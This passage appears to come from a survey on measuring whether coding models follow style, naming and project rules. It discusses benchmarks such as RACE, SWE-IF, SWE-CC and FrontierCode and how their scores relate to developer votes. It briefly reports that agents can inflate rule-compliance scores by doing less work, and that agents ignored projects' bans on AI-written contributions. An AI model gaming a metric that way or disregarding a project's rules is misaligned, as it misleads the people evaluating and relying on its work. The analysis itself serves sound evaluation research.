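The two compliance rates limit the share of tasks on which the model meets both demands in separate runs, just as correctness and compliance limit the joint score. In the example, that share is between 37% and 40%. No program can meet both demands at once, so if a model ignored the demands, its two rates would add up to no more than 100%, apart from chance. An average near 50% can therefore mean that the model ignored both demands. Such a model could still meet both on some tasks by luck if its style varied from run to run, which is a reason to publish the two rates as well. The test programs must contain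 names of two or more words, since one-word names fit both styles.

Knowing how a model fails also helps distinguish obedience from habit. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) asked models ordinary questions but told them to give something other than the usual answer, such as a wrong option or twice the correct answer. The failure rate is the share of questions on which a model still gives the usual answer, out of those it answered correctly under the normal instruction. On a reading-comprehension test, the rate was 95.7% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model and 4.2% for the largest they tested.

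The equivalent for naming is the share of tasks where the model writes snake case when asked for camel case, out of the tasks where it wrote snake case on request. If this happens on 49 of the 97 tasks in the example, the rate is 51%. This is lower than the 60% of programs that failed the demand for camel case because some of those programs mixed the two styles. A mixed program suggests that the model tried to comply and slipped, while a program entirely in snake case suggests that the demand had no effect.

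Some requirements, such as security, have no opposite worth testing, because nobody wants insecure code. For these, the only comparison available is a baseline prompt that leaves the requirement out. For time complexity, BigO(Bench) includes both a baseline with no stated requirement and requests for slower complexity classes.

### Preferences in RACE

Zheng and colleagues compared opposite demands for naming and for loop type, and loose limits on length with tight ones. These are some of the compliance rates, in percent, with the average over all six of RACE's naming demands:

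| Model | Camel case | Snake case | Naming average | `while` loops | `for` loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.2 | 97.0 | 95.5 | 98.8 | 98.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.7 | 98.8 | 87.0 | 97.0 | 94.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 88.4 | 57.9 | 85.6 | 73.8 | 93.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 17.1 | 97.6 | 64.9 | 78.7 | 92.7 |
| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct | 2.4 | 98.2 | 58.2 | 42.7 | 95.7 |

CodeLlama's rates for camel case and snake case add up to 100.6%, so there is almost no evidence that the requested style affected its naming. Its naming average is still 58.2%.

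Of the 27 models with published naming results, 16 complied less than 30% of the time when asked for camel case throughout, and all 16 are specialised for code. The only other code-specialised model, DeepSeek-Coder-33B, reached 73.2%, and the ten general-purpose models all exceeded 40%. Llama3-8B, a small general-purpose model, reached 88.4%, so size doesn't explain the difference. Training heavily on Python, where snake case is the convention, may have strengthened the code models' habit of using it or weakened their ability to follow instructions. Zheng and colleagues argue that developers of code models should preserve the models' general ability to follow instructions.

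Habit doesn't explain every gap between opposite demands. GPT-4o-mini complied 86.6% of the time when asked for camel case in function names alone, and 95.1% when asked for it in variable names alone. If it had followed each demand as often when given both, it would have complied with both at least 81.7% of the time. It did so only 42.7% of the time, so combining the demands seems to have made them harder to follow. Llama3-8B is the only model that did much worse on snake case than on camel case, but its correctness also fell, from 49.4% with no demand to 31.7%. A preference for camel case wouldn't lower correctness, so many of its answers may have contained no usable code.

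The loop results are weaker evidence, because many short Python exercises need no explicit loop. A program without one could meet both demands if the checker tests only for the forbidden kind of loop.

Any program that meets the tight length limits also meets the loose ones, so comparing the two doesn't test opposite demands. To separate habit from difficulty, the evaluator would have to measure how many programs already meet the tight limits when the prompt doesn't mention length. For prompts with no demand, Zheng and colleagues publish how often the programs are correct, but not their naming, length or loop type. They infer the models' habits from Python's conventions and the gaps in compliance.

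### Habits vary by model and language

A baseline measured on one model can be useless for judging another. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much 88 models commented their code on contest problems. Comments made up 0.1% of OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B's output and 71.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although both solved about 81% of the problems. Asking for comments therefore tests obedience in Nemotron but barely tests it in Gemini, which comments heavily anyway. The reverse is true of asking for no comments.

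A strong habit doesn't always prevent compliance. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of instructions that contradict what models usually learn in training, includes 198 requests for code without comments, half in English and half in Chinese. On the English requests, 22 models, all since replaced, scored between 61.8% and 86.2%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 75.6%. A user could easily want code without comments, although *Inverse IFEval* concedes that its instructions may have little practical meaning and compares them to IQ questions. That description fits its requests for deliberately wrong answers.

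Habits also depend on the programming language. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) compared GitHub projects with and without signs of model-written commits. In each language, the projects with such signs more often used whichever naming case was already common for functions. This is only an association, but it suggests that a naming requirement that goes against a model's habit in Python may match its habit in Java. An evaluator should therefore measure the baseline separately for each model and language.

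### Do current models still resist?

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the defaults of four coding agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. They asked each agent to add a feature to a small web application and gave it six choices where either option worked, such as returning an ID as a number or as text. With no relevant examples in the project, all four agents defaulted to the same option for each choice, such as returning IDs as numbers.

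These defaults were easy to override. When the existing code consistently used the other option, the agents used that option too in 359 of 360 trials. Two of the agents then received a written rule that contradicted the existing code, and in 59 of 60 trials they obeyed it and produced working code. Without the rule, they chose the requested option in none of 60 trials, so nearly all of the compliance came from the rule.

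Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, controlled for habit by giving opposite instructions in different projects. They built 40 Python projects involving 16 kinds of convention, such as whether to use `print` or `logging`, and asked for each option in about half the projects where the choice came up. An agent that always followed its own preference would therefore have matched the instructions about half the time. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol matched them in 90.1% of choices. However, the Claude agent followed the instructions less than half the time on two kinds of convention, concerning money and configuration, so even a balanced test needs to report results for each kind.

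These studies suggest that models now rarely let habit override a clear written requirement to use a common convention. The remaining failures may be concentrated in a few requirements, as Tang (2026) found in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*. Across 247 runs by several combinations of models, the code met 96.8% of 1,482 constraints. Compliance was 99.8% for ordinary constraints and 90.5% for those Tang expected to conflict with the models' habits. Most failures came from two web-design tasks, where models broke one styling constraint in 81% of runs and another in 90%.

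Tang attributes those failures to habit, but conflicting demands could explain some of them, because one task required both a single output file and a styling method that needs a separate file. Tang also tested eight other bans on common Python tools and methods. The published counts show no failures for seven of them and a failure every time for the ban on the `urllib` library. Tang chose these bans by predicting what the model would do, so a baseline is missing here too. The model may have obeyed some of the bans only because it wouldn't have used the banned tool or method anyway.

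### Memorised answers

*Contamination* means that a test's answers have leaked into a model's training data, which can inflate correctness scores. Zheng and colleagues argue that RACE resists contamination because a model that has memorised one solution can't adapt it to the user's demands.

To test this, they deliberately leaked the answers. They started from StarCoderBase-7B, a model whose developers had kept HumanEval and MBPP out of its training data, and gave it some basic instruction training. They then trained one copy on problems and answers from RACE's four sources and another on the same number of unrelated programming examples. After ten epochs, or passes through the data, the scores were:

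| Score | Clean copy | Copy with leaked answers |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 22.6 | 97.6 |
| MBPP+ | 33.1 | 98.4 |
| ClassEval | 13.0 | 89.0 |
| LeetCode | 7.2 | 97.8 |
| RACE score | 19.1 | 43.8 |

Compliance was 10 percentage points lower in the copy with leaked answers than in the clean copy. But the contaminated copy's RACE score, which Zheng and colleagues describe as the share of programs that are both correct and compliant, was more than double the clean copy's. A ranking by that score would still place the contaminated copy well above the clean one, so RACE resists contamination only partially.

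The description of the score may be inaccurate. The clean copy's 19.1 is slightly above its average correctness on the four collections, 19.0, whereas a score that also requires compliance should normally be lower. If the figure is RACE's usual total, a quarter of it is plain correctness, which alone would account for about 19 of the 24.7 points gained. The leak would then have raised scores on the parts of the benchmark that state demands much less than it raised the total. Reporting correctness and the joint score separately would settle this.

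It is also unclear whether memorisation caused the fall in compliance. The leaked answers came without style demands, so the model may have learned to write in their style whatever the prompt asked for. The timing supports this explanation, because the model had almost stopped commenting on request before it could reproduce most of the answers. Compliance with demands for comments fell from 47% to 2.4% after one epoch, but even after two epochs the model solved only 40.9% of HumanEval+. Compliance with naming and length demands also fell sharply at first, then partly recovered as training went on.

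The clean copy had the same amount of training, so fine-tuning alone can't explain the difference. But its examples differed from the leaked ones in other ways besides not appearing in the test. A better control would be a copy trained on answers to other problems, written in the same bare style as the leaked ones. If its compliance fell just as far, the cause would be the style of the answers, not the leak.

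The experiment also tests only the kind of leak that RACE resists best. Zheng and colleagues have released their demands, so someone could generate compliant solutions to every problem and train a model on them, which would raise correctness and compliance together. A large gap between correctness and the joint score also doesn't prove that answers have leaked. When Zheng and colleagues asked CodeQwen1.5-7B for camel case, 75.6% of its programs were correct but only 9.1% were both correct and compliant. That gap could just come from a habit of using another naming style.

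### Familiar kinds of demand

A model can also do well because it has practised the kinds of demand in the test, even if every task is new. IFEval, a popular test of instructions about general text, uses only 25 templates, such as a maximum number of sentences or a required keyword. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) wrote 58 new kinds of constraint that a program can check and attached them to unpublished user prompts to create IFBench, a benchmark of 300 prompts. Leading models of the time, such as Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench, while even some small models exceeded 80% on IFEval.

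Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. The gap between scores on IFEval and on their new benchmark doesn't prove this on its own, because they chose the new constraints partly for being challenging. One requires two statements for every question, which may be hard for a model regardless of its training.

Their training experiments are better evidence, since the test stays the same while the training changes. A model trained on IFEval's constraints with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20, consistently scored lower than one trained on the test's range. Training on a wider range that included the test's worked as well or better. The effect of leaving a whole category of constraints out of training depended on the category. Scores fell most without length or keyword constraints, but barely changed without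 those on capital letters or format.

None of this was about coding style, but the same could happen with code. A developer who trains a model on VeriCode's 30 demands might raise its SWE-IF score without making it any better at following other demands.

Training on checkable constraints can also make the rest of the answer worse. One of Pyatkin and colleagues' models improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench after such training, but fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval, a test of general response quality. In one example, a model answered a question about flower prices by repeating the required keywords. For code, a joint score would detect this kind of harm if the program stopped working, but not if it only became harder to read.

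Evaluators should therefore keep some kinds of requirement out of the public set, as well as some tasks. If the public requirements cover only names, comments and length, for example, a held-back one could ban recursion. Putting new numbers in a public template helps, but a model trained on a wide range of line limits may have practised those too.

The private demands shouldn't be harder than the public ones, or a gap between them will look like overfitting. One way to avoid this is to write all the demands first and then choose at random which to publish. With only a few dozen demands, the two groups could still differ by chance, so it helps to test a model that predates publication:

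| Model | Public demands | Private demands |
|---|---|---|
| Released before publication | 70% | 66% |
| Released after publication | 90% | 72% |

In this invented example, the older model's results suggest that the private demands are about four points harder for reasons other than practice. The newer model gained 20 points on the public demands but only 6 on the private ones. About 14 points of its public gain probably came from familiarity with those kinds of demand, and that part of the gain probably wouldn't help a user with a different request.

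## Testing demands set by a project or changed during a conversation

A developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug in an existing project rarely types out the project's conventions. They may be written in an instruction file for agents or a guide for human contributors, or they may only be evident from the code. The developer may also add or change demands during the conversation. An evaluator therefore has to work out which rules apply to a task and what evidence would show compliance. Failures are also harder to interpret, because the agent may have ignored a rule or never found it.

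### What projects ask for

AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md are text files at the top level of a project that tell coding agents how to work on it. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) looked for them in 22,854 popular, active GitHub projects in October 2026. At least one file was present in 26.3% of the projects and in 59.6% of the 89 most popular. Among projects with either file, the median length was 818 words, counting both files together, and a tenth had more than 3,010 words.

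Zarzycki used language models to split the text into 341,852 statements, about 57 per project, and to sort them by kind and subject. On average, 53% of a project's statements were rules, and the rest were descriptions and references.

| Subject | Projects with at least one rule on it |
|---|---|
| The code and its artefacts, in any respect | 88.7% |
| Code conventions and quality | 74.4% |
| Documentation | 61.7% |
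| Testing | 60.2% |

The shares are percentages of projects that have instructions. The census has no separate figure for code comments. The closest figure covers the names, descriptions and comments of tests together. Of the files with rules on writing tests, 10.3% require something of these and 1.7% prohibit something. The split by subject is also rough. When Zarzycki coded 60 statements by hand, his coding agreed with the models' about 82% of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description, but only 43% to 50% of the time on its subject area.

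These files contain more rules than a benchmark prompt, but many of the rules are conditional. SWE-IF gives a model five demands per task, while a project with 57 statements has about 30 rules. If all 30 applied and an agent met each one 97% of the time, it would meet all of them on only 40% of tasks. Usually far fewer apply. Over half of the projects have a rule that applies only at a particular point in the work, and over half state an exception to a rule.

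### Turning a project's rules into checks

Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, built the fullest example of such a test. Their benchmark, SWE-CC, draws on the developer documentation of 12 open-source Python projects, including the web framework Django. They had Claude Opus 5 extract 1,759 rules, each with a single requirement, and admitted a rule only if it passed three tests:

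- **Inspectable evidence.** A checker must have something to open, such as a file or a commit message, and the evaluator must be able to write down what failure looks like. If that takes a word like "reasonably" or "appropriate", the rule is out.
- **Contributor actions.** The rule must govern what the agent itself does, which excludes instructions to maintainers about releases or reviews.
- **Mandatory requirement.** The project must require the behaviour instead of recommending it.

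Only 989 rules passed the tests of evidence and contributor actions, and removing the 166 that were recommendations left 823. The scores therefore don't cover advice or matters of judgment, though reviewers may care a great deal about some of these.

Each admitted rule became a small program with a precondition, which finds the things the rule applies to, and a postcondition, which tests each of them. For example, a rule from SymPy, a mathematics library, limits the first line of the message on each commit (a saved set of changes) to 71 characters. The precondition selects every commit the agent made, and the postcondition checks the length of each message's first line. If the agent made no commits, the verdict is "not applicable" instead of a pass.

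The evidence a checker needs depends on the rule:

| What the checker opens | Example | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| The finished files or the commit message | Keep the first line to 71 characters | 684 |
| The project before and after the change | Add a test that fails on the old code | 66 |
| A log of what the agent did | Run the tests before committing | 73 |

The evaluator also has to decide which code to hold the agent responsible for. If an agent corrects one line in a file where 50 older lines are too long, failing it for those lines would reflect earlier programmers' work. SWE-CC applies formatting rules only to lines the agent changed. But if the agent edits a function, it must also keep that function's docstring consistent with the code.

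Projects' rules are often inexact or hard to check. Dang and colleagues labelled 529 of their 823 checks as approximate, because the documentation left part of the meaning open or no simple program could decide it. Django, for example, requires the subject line of a commit message to be in the past tense. The checker accepts a leading verb that ends in "-ed" or appears in a list of 118 irregular forms. Its results matched a human reader's on 99.6% of 3,661 commits, though other approximations may be less accurate. Two software engineers audited 150 of the checkers and accepted about 87%. Most of the faults were preconditions that were too broad, so an agent could fail a rule that didn't apply.

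A general set of demands can't replace testing against each project's own rules. Only 12 of the 823 rules resemble a rule in another project, and some projects' rules contradict each other. For example, Django requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask prohibits one.

### Finding a rule and following it

Dang and colleagues gave agents 500 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs with unit tests, and had them prepare complete contributions with commits and descriptions. They tested four models from 2026, mostly cheaper ones, in two agent programs. In one setting, the prompt linked to the project's documentation and told the agent to consult it. In the other, a local file listed all the extracted rules.

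With only the links, the agents passed the unit tests on 75% to 94% of tasks but broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. The local file raised compliance by 8.75 percentage points on average and barely changed correctness. The effect varied greatly by subject, as these compliance rates from one of the agent programs, mini-SWE-agent, show:

| Subject of the rules | With links | With a local file |
|---|---|---|
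| Language and framework style | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| Tests and test style | 67.4% | 71.4% |
| Documentation and docstrings | 62.7% | 61.1% |
| Git and commit conventions | 59.9% | 87.0% |
| Descriptions and release notes | 36.4% | 51.6% |
| Use of AI | 15.3% | 26.6% |

The headline figure is a poor measure of compliance with rules about code, because rules on the use of AI account for about 40% of the violations with links, though they make up only 4% of the rule set. That share comes from combining the rates above with the published number of verdicts in each category. The agents complied with style and documentation rules, taken together, about 80% of the time.

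Dang and colleagues also report that half of the violations occurred during the work instead of in the final submission. But their rubric puts rules about disclosing how the code was produced in the same category as rules about running tests, so many of these violations may be failures to disclose.

The high score for style is weak evidence that the agents followed the projects' rules. When given links to the documentation, they tried to open it in 28.9% of runs and obtained any of its rules in 12.6%. Most of the compliance must therefore have come from habit, imitating nearby code, or what the models had learned about these well-known projects in training. The local file made the largest difference for commit conventions, which vary more between projects.

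Logging whether the agent opened the rules file distinguishes failures to find the rules from failures to follow them. In mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.6 Luna opened the local file every time, and its compliance rose from 51.8% to 67.6%. Kimi K2.5 opened it in 42.6% of runs, and its compliance rose by one point. Luna's remaining violations are therefore failures to follow the rules, whereas many of Kimi's occurred in runs where it never opened the file.

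Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, found that agents failed even more often to find a project's rules. Their benchmark, RepoComplianceBench, has 106 tasks from projects that restrict or regulate AI-written contributions. Without help, four agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs, and none declined to contribute to a project that bans such work. After being told which rule they had broken, agents that had skipped required checks ran them in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the agent, but few withdrew a banned contribution.

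Agents can also raise their compliance rate by doing less. In an example from Dang and colleagues, a one-line commit with no description triggers 6 rules and meets them all, while a fuller contribution triggers 24 and meets 23, so it scores lower despite being more useful. They therefore report the share of a project's rules that each contribution triggers. This also shows that the tasks left 304 of the 823 rules untested across all 8,000 runs, mostly because fixing a bug doesn't involve the work those rules govern.

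### Rules that stand only in the code

Some conventions are unwritten, so the evaluator has to infer them from examples without making them too broad. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* with Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates. Its `first` and `random` filters each return one item from a list, or a special "undefined" value that the user can configure if the list is empty.

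This suggests a rule that any filter that reduces a list to a single value should do the same. To test it, their system lists the functions the rule would cover and looks for exceptions. `last`, `min` and `max` fit, but `sum` normally returns zero for an empty list and `join` returns an empty string, so the rule holds only for filters that select an item from the list. The number of examples can also overstate the evidence, since `min` and `max` share a helper function and so count as one piece of evidence.

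RepoNorm, the system that He and colleagues built, writes guidance for agents, but an evaluator could use the same method to write checks. They tested the guidance on a separate benchmark, RepoNormBench, which has 121 tasks from six fairly small Python projects. The benchmark's 160 rules come from documentation, configuration and code, and about eight apply to each task. Unit tests score correctness separately.

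The benchmark divides its rules into contribution rules, which cover tests, documentation, changelogs, style and type annotations, and behavioural rules, which cover matters such as compatibility and public interfaces. Behavioural rules overlap with correctness, so contribution rules are closer to the demands of earlier sections. In each cell below, the left figure is without RepoNorm's guidance and the right figure is with it:

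| Model | Contribution rules met | Behavioural rules met | Correct | Correct and every rule met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.8% → 49.2% | 96.5% → 96.0% | 59.5% → 68.6% | 3.3% → 8.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32.2% → 43.4% | 94.8% → 93.8% | 44.6% → 52.1% | 2.5% → 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.3% → 33.3% | 87.6% → 90.3% | 30.6% → 36.4% | 0.8% → 1.7% |

Without guidance, DeepSeek averages 65.6% over all the rules, which doesn't reflect its performance on either kind of rule well. All three models clearly improve on contribution rules, but the gains in the last two columns could be due to chance. For example, DeepSeek's joint score rose from 4 tasks to 10, which isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

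He and colleagues also label whether each task's description mentions each rule. When the description omitted a rule, DeepSeek complied 52.1% of the time without guidance and 61.3% with it. An evaluator should report results for these rules separately, because failing to infer an unwritten convention is a different fault from ignoring a stated demand.

The documentation checks detect only whether the agent changed the required document, so a false changelog entry passes. When He et al. planted 341 violations to test their checkers, the checkers missed 39, all of them misleading documentation. RepoNorm's advantage remained when they excluded the documentation checks.

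### Demands that change during a conversation

When a user adds or revises demands, the evaluator needs a list of those in force after each turn. Suppose a user is working on the pair-finding function:

| Turn | Request | Demands to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write the function so that it runs in linear time | Linear time |
| 2 | Add a comment for each line | Linear time, line comments |
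| 3 | Use constant extra memory, even if it's slower | Constant memory, line comments |
| 4 | Raise an error if no pair exists | Constant memory, line comments |

Turn 3 replaces the demand for linear time, so a test that still enforced it would fail a model for doing what the user asked. Without the words "even if it's slower", it would be unclear whether the user had given up on speed. The model also has to rewrite most of the function, and the new lines need comments even though the user doesn't repeat that demand. Turn 4 changes only what the program computes, so it needs new unit tests. It also shows whether the code still meets the style demands after an ordinary edit.

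After each turn, the evaluator should rerun the unit tests and every check in force, and save the verdicts for each program. Let *a*ᵢⱼ(*t*) be 1 if program *i* meets demand *j* after turn *t*, and let *s* be the turn when the user stated the demand. The demand's survival rate is then

$$\text{Survival}_j(t) = \frac{\sum_i a_{ij}(s)\,a_{ij}(t)}{\sum_i a_{ij}(s)}$$

The survival rate is the share of programs that still meet a demand, out of those that met it at first. Overall compliance rates aren't enough to calculate it, because some programs that missed the demand at first may meet it later. For example, o4-mini's compliance with the first demand in SWE-IF's step-by-step editing fell from 88.5% to 81.4%. The survival rate could therefore be anywhere between 79%, if every program that first missed the demand later met it, and 92%, if none did.

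A model may stop meeting an earlier demand because it lost track of the demand or because a later request made the demand harder to meet. To tell these apart, the evaluator can give a fresh copy of the model the code from just before the last edit, with the new request and all the demands in force in one prompt. If the copy complies more often, the conversation probably caused some of the failures.

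*CodeIF-Bench* reruns earlier tests in this way. Its 122 Python tasks come with 879 additional instructions, whose nine types its researchers derived from real code-review comments. Some types, such as code standards, concern style, while others, such as exception handling, change what the program does. At each round, a program succeeds only if it passes the tests for the original task and for every instruction so far. These are the success rates on tasks that don't depend on other code in a project:

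| Model | Task alone | One instruction, same prompt | One instruction, next turn | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 54.3% | 51.4% | 46.2% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 61.4% | 47.3% | 50.1% | 29.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 50.9% | 48.6% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.3% | 45.1% | 47.4% | 28.1% |

Newer models have since replaced all four. Moving one instruction to the next turn made little difference for most of them. Programs had to pass more tests over several turns, so the drop in success may not all be due to forgetting. Adding one instruction multiplied DeepSeek-V3's success rate by 0.83. If the last column covers four instructions, applying that factor for each predicts about 26%, slightly below the actual 28.1%. GPT-4o also scored above its prediction. Claude and GPT-4-Turbo scored below their predictions of 31% and 44%, a larger drop than the extra tests alone would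 suggest.

Existing code made the instructions much harder to follow. On tasks that depend on other code in the same file, Claude's success rate fell from 56.6% to 26.3% when the prompt included one additional instruction.

Users also repeat demands that the model has missed. MultiCodeIF tested this by giving the model feedback on violated constraints, and compliance rose from 63.0% to 83.4% over four rounds. This is useful to a developer who has an automatic checker, but someone without one would first have to notice the violations. Average compliance also rises when a model fixes two constraints but breaks another, a loss that the survival rate would show.

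### Asking whether a maintainer would merge the change

An evaluator can ask whether a project's maintainers would merge a change, meaning accept it into the code, instead of checking each rule. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, built a benchmark around this question at Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing criteria for what they would accept. A change scores zero if it fails any blocker, a criterion it must meet to be merged. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Tests and scripts check the criteria where possible, and a language model judges qualities such as readability.

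One task in a C++ project was to add a function that prints warnings and use it for every existing warning message. For messages of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for only the first line and printed the rest directly to the same place. The output was identical, but a later change to the function would have affected only part of each message. The maintainer made this a blocker. This method can catch such a problem, but a general list of style rules would probably not have anticipated it.

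METR (2026), an evaluation group, found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote the changes and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to a review.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on requirements an agent should infer, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the prompt doesn't mention. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

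A merge verdict also determines how much each fault matters, which a list of separate rules does not. However, very different faults can produce the same score. An excellent change with one blocking flaw scores zero, and so does a change that doesn't work. A model that avoids blocking flaws on half of the tasks and earns 90% of the available weight on those tasks scores 45%, as does one that avoids them on 60% of tasks and earns 75%.

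Changes in the ranking are equally hard to explain. The model SWE-2 ranked third of the eight models that Cognition compared on the previous version, with 50.0%, and sixth on the new one, with 23.9%. The stricter criteria, the larger tasks or the different mix of projects could each have caused the drop in rank.

The verdict can show almost nothing about whether a change meets stated demands about style. Lu and colleagues treat style and readability as signals of quality that would not necessarily block a merge, so a change can pass without meeting those demands. Maintainers also disagree about how important such demands are. In Zarzycki's census, 7.0% of the instruction files with rules on code review include a rule to check matters such as style and naming, and 7.7% include a rule not to.

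An evaluator can recover some of the lost detail by publishing the verdict on each criterion alongside the total. The evaluator can also fix the violations in a rejected change one at a time, asking the maintainer again after each fix. If the maintainer accepts the change once a missing changelog entry is added, the changelog rule decided the outcome. If the maintainer still rejects the change after every listed violation is fixed, the list is missing something the maintainer cares about.

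## Whether compliance scores track what developers want

A compliance test can give correct verdicts and still be useless if developers don't care about the demands in it. To show that the score measures something developers value, an evaluator needs evidence from outside the benchmark. There are three main kinds:

- **Votes between models.** People choose between two models' answers, and an evaluator checks whether the models with higher compliance scores win more often.
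- **Ratings by the person who set the demand.** A developer states what they want and then judges the code they get.
- **Outcomes.** Researchers record what developers do with the code, such as whether they accept it, how much they edit it and how long they take to review it.

Votes are by far the most plentiful of these, but they are the least informative about any particular demand.

### Votes and correctness benchmarks

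*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from developers at work. Its extension for a popular code editor shows two completions from different models, and accepting one counts as a vote for the model that wrote it. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The resulting ranking correlated weakly with the rankings from three correctness benchmarks (0.10, −0.15 and −0.10). It correlated more strongly (0.62) with the ranking from coding votes on LMArena, a website where people enter a prompt and choose between two models' answers.

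Chi and colleagues attribute the low correlations to differences in the tasks. Only 18% of their users' tasks involved designing algorithms, which many benchmarks focus on. The models' win rates also depended much more on the type of task than on the programming language.

Zhong and colleagues cite these correlations as a sign that correctness scores miss much of what users value. But with at most ten models, an observed correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.6 to 0.7. All ten models were also strong, so small differences can change their ranking. The votes also can't directly test a compliance score, because developers aren't asked to state any demands when they use the extension.

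### SWE-IF scores and LMArena ratings

Zhong and colleagues went further and compared SWE-IF scores with LMArena's coding ratings, which summarise more than 800,000 votes. On the rating scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes between two models. For each model, they combined pass@1 on the original tasks with compliance when the prompt contained one demand:

$$\text{combined score} = \alpha \times \text{compliance} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{correctness}$$

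They then tried values of α from 0 to 1 to see which gave the highest correlation with the ratings. On practical tasks, the best weight on compliance was 0.4 by Pearson correlation, which uses the sizes of the scores, and 0.7 by Spearman correlation, which uses only their order. The published scores give these Pearson correlations:

| Tasks | Models with ratings | Correctness alone | Compliance alone | Best mix |
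|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | 30 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Contest | 23 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that human preference reflects both correctness and compliance, and that users care more about compliance in everyday coding and more about correctness in contest problems.

The second conclusion doesn't follow. Both rows use the same voters' ratings, so the difference between them must come from the benchmarks. On practical tasks, all but two of the 30 models have correctness scores between 44% and 53%, and GPT-5 scores lower than GPT-4o. Because correctness barely separates the models on these tasks, it leaves much of the variation in ratings for compliance to explain. On contest problems, correctness ranges from 22% to 85%, and adding compliance raises the correlation by only 0.01.

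The first conclusion is more plausible, but the method favours it. Since α can be 0 or 1, the best mix of correctness and compliance can never do worse than either alone on the data used to choose it. A fairer test would choose α using some companies' models and measure the correlation on other companies' models.

The data also can't determine the weight precisely. On practical tasks, any α from 0.2 to 0.7 gives a Pearson correlation between 0.73 and 0.75, so the difference between the two "best" weights means little. Even at a weight of 0.4, compliance has a larger effect on the combined score than correctness does, because compliance scores vary about twice as much between models.

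There may be hundreds of thousands of votes, but they reduce to one rating per model, so the sample size for the correlation is the number of models. With 30 models, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval of about 0.45 to 0.85. Even this interval is too narrow, because the calculation counts six Claude models as six independent data points.

### Could general ability explain the correlation?

A more capable model will probably solve more problems, follow more instructions and win more votes, even if no voter cares about the instructions in SWE-IF. The published scores can partly test this explanation. Controlling for correctness on practical tasks lowers the correlation between compliance and rating from 0.70 to an estimated 0.49. Contest problems are probably a better measure of general ability, because models' scores on them vary more. Among the 23 models with both scores, controlling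 for correctness on contest problems lowers the correlation between practical-task compliance and rating from 0.73 to 0.39. With so few models, a correlation of 0.39 could be due to chance.

The voters also wrote their own prompts rather than using SWE-IF's tasks and demands, and many of those prompts probably contained no style demands. Some models are rated higher than models that complied more. For example, DeepSeek-V3 met 68% of demands on practical tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet met 81%, but DeepSeek-V3 is rated slightly higher, 1431 to 1418.

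*CriterAlign* (2026) compares the reasons people gave for preferring one piece of code with the reasons a model judge gave. When both programs were correct, people put completeness and adherence to requirements above efficiency and maintainability. This supports the idea that compliance matters, but the finding relies on a language model's summary of people's reasons, and "requirements" may include what the program does as well as how it is written.

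Pooling the votes also hides differences between users. *WebCoderBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated web applications, set the weights of its measures with a questionnaire. Respondents in code-related jobs put more weight on code quality and maintainability, while designers favoured visual quality. A single α for all voters would average over such groups.

The SWE-IF analysis still suggests that people tend to prefer coding models that follow these demands better, and that on practical tasks compliance helps predict those preferences beyond what pass@1 does. This doesn't depend on a few weak models, since without the two least correct ones, the correlation with ratings falls to 0.46 for correctness but only to 0.63 for compliance. An evaluator choosing between models for everyday coding therefore has some reason to look at both scores. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the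 relationship may differ for current ones.

### A score based on developers' reviews

*Beyond Pass@k*, presented at ICML in 2026, collected judgments directly from developers. Its benchmark, PairEval, pairs 1,800 coding tasks with profiles of developers' preferred styles and includes review annotations from 120 developers. The Human-Centric Composite Score (HCCS) combines readability, adherence to style and ease of review.

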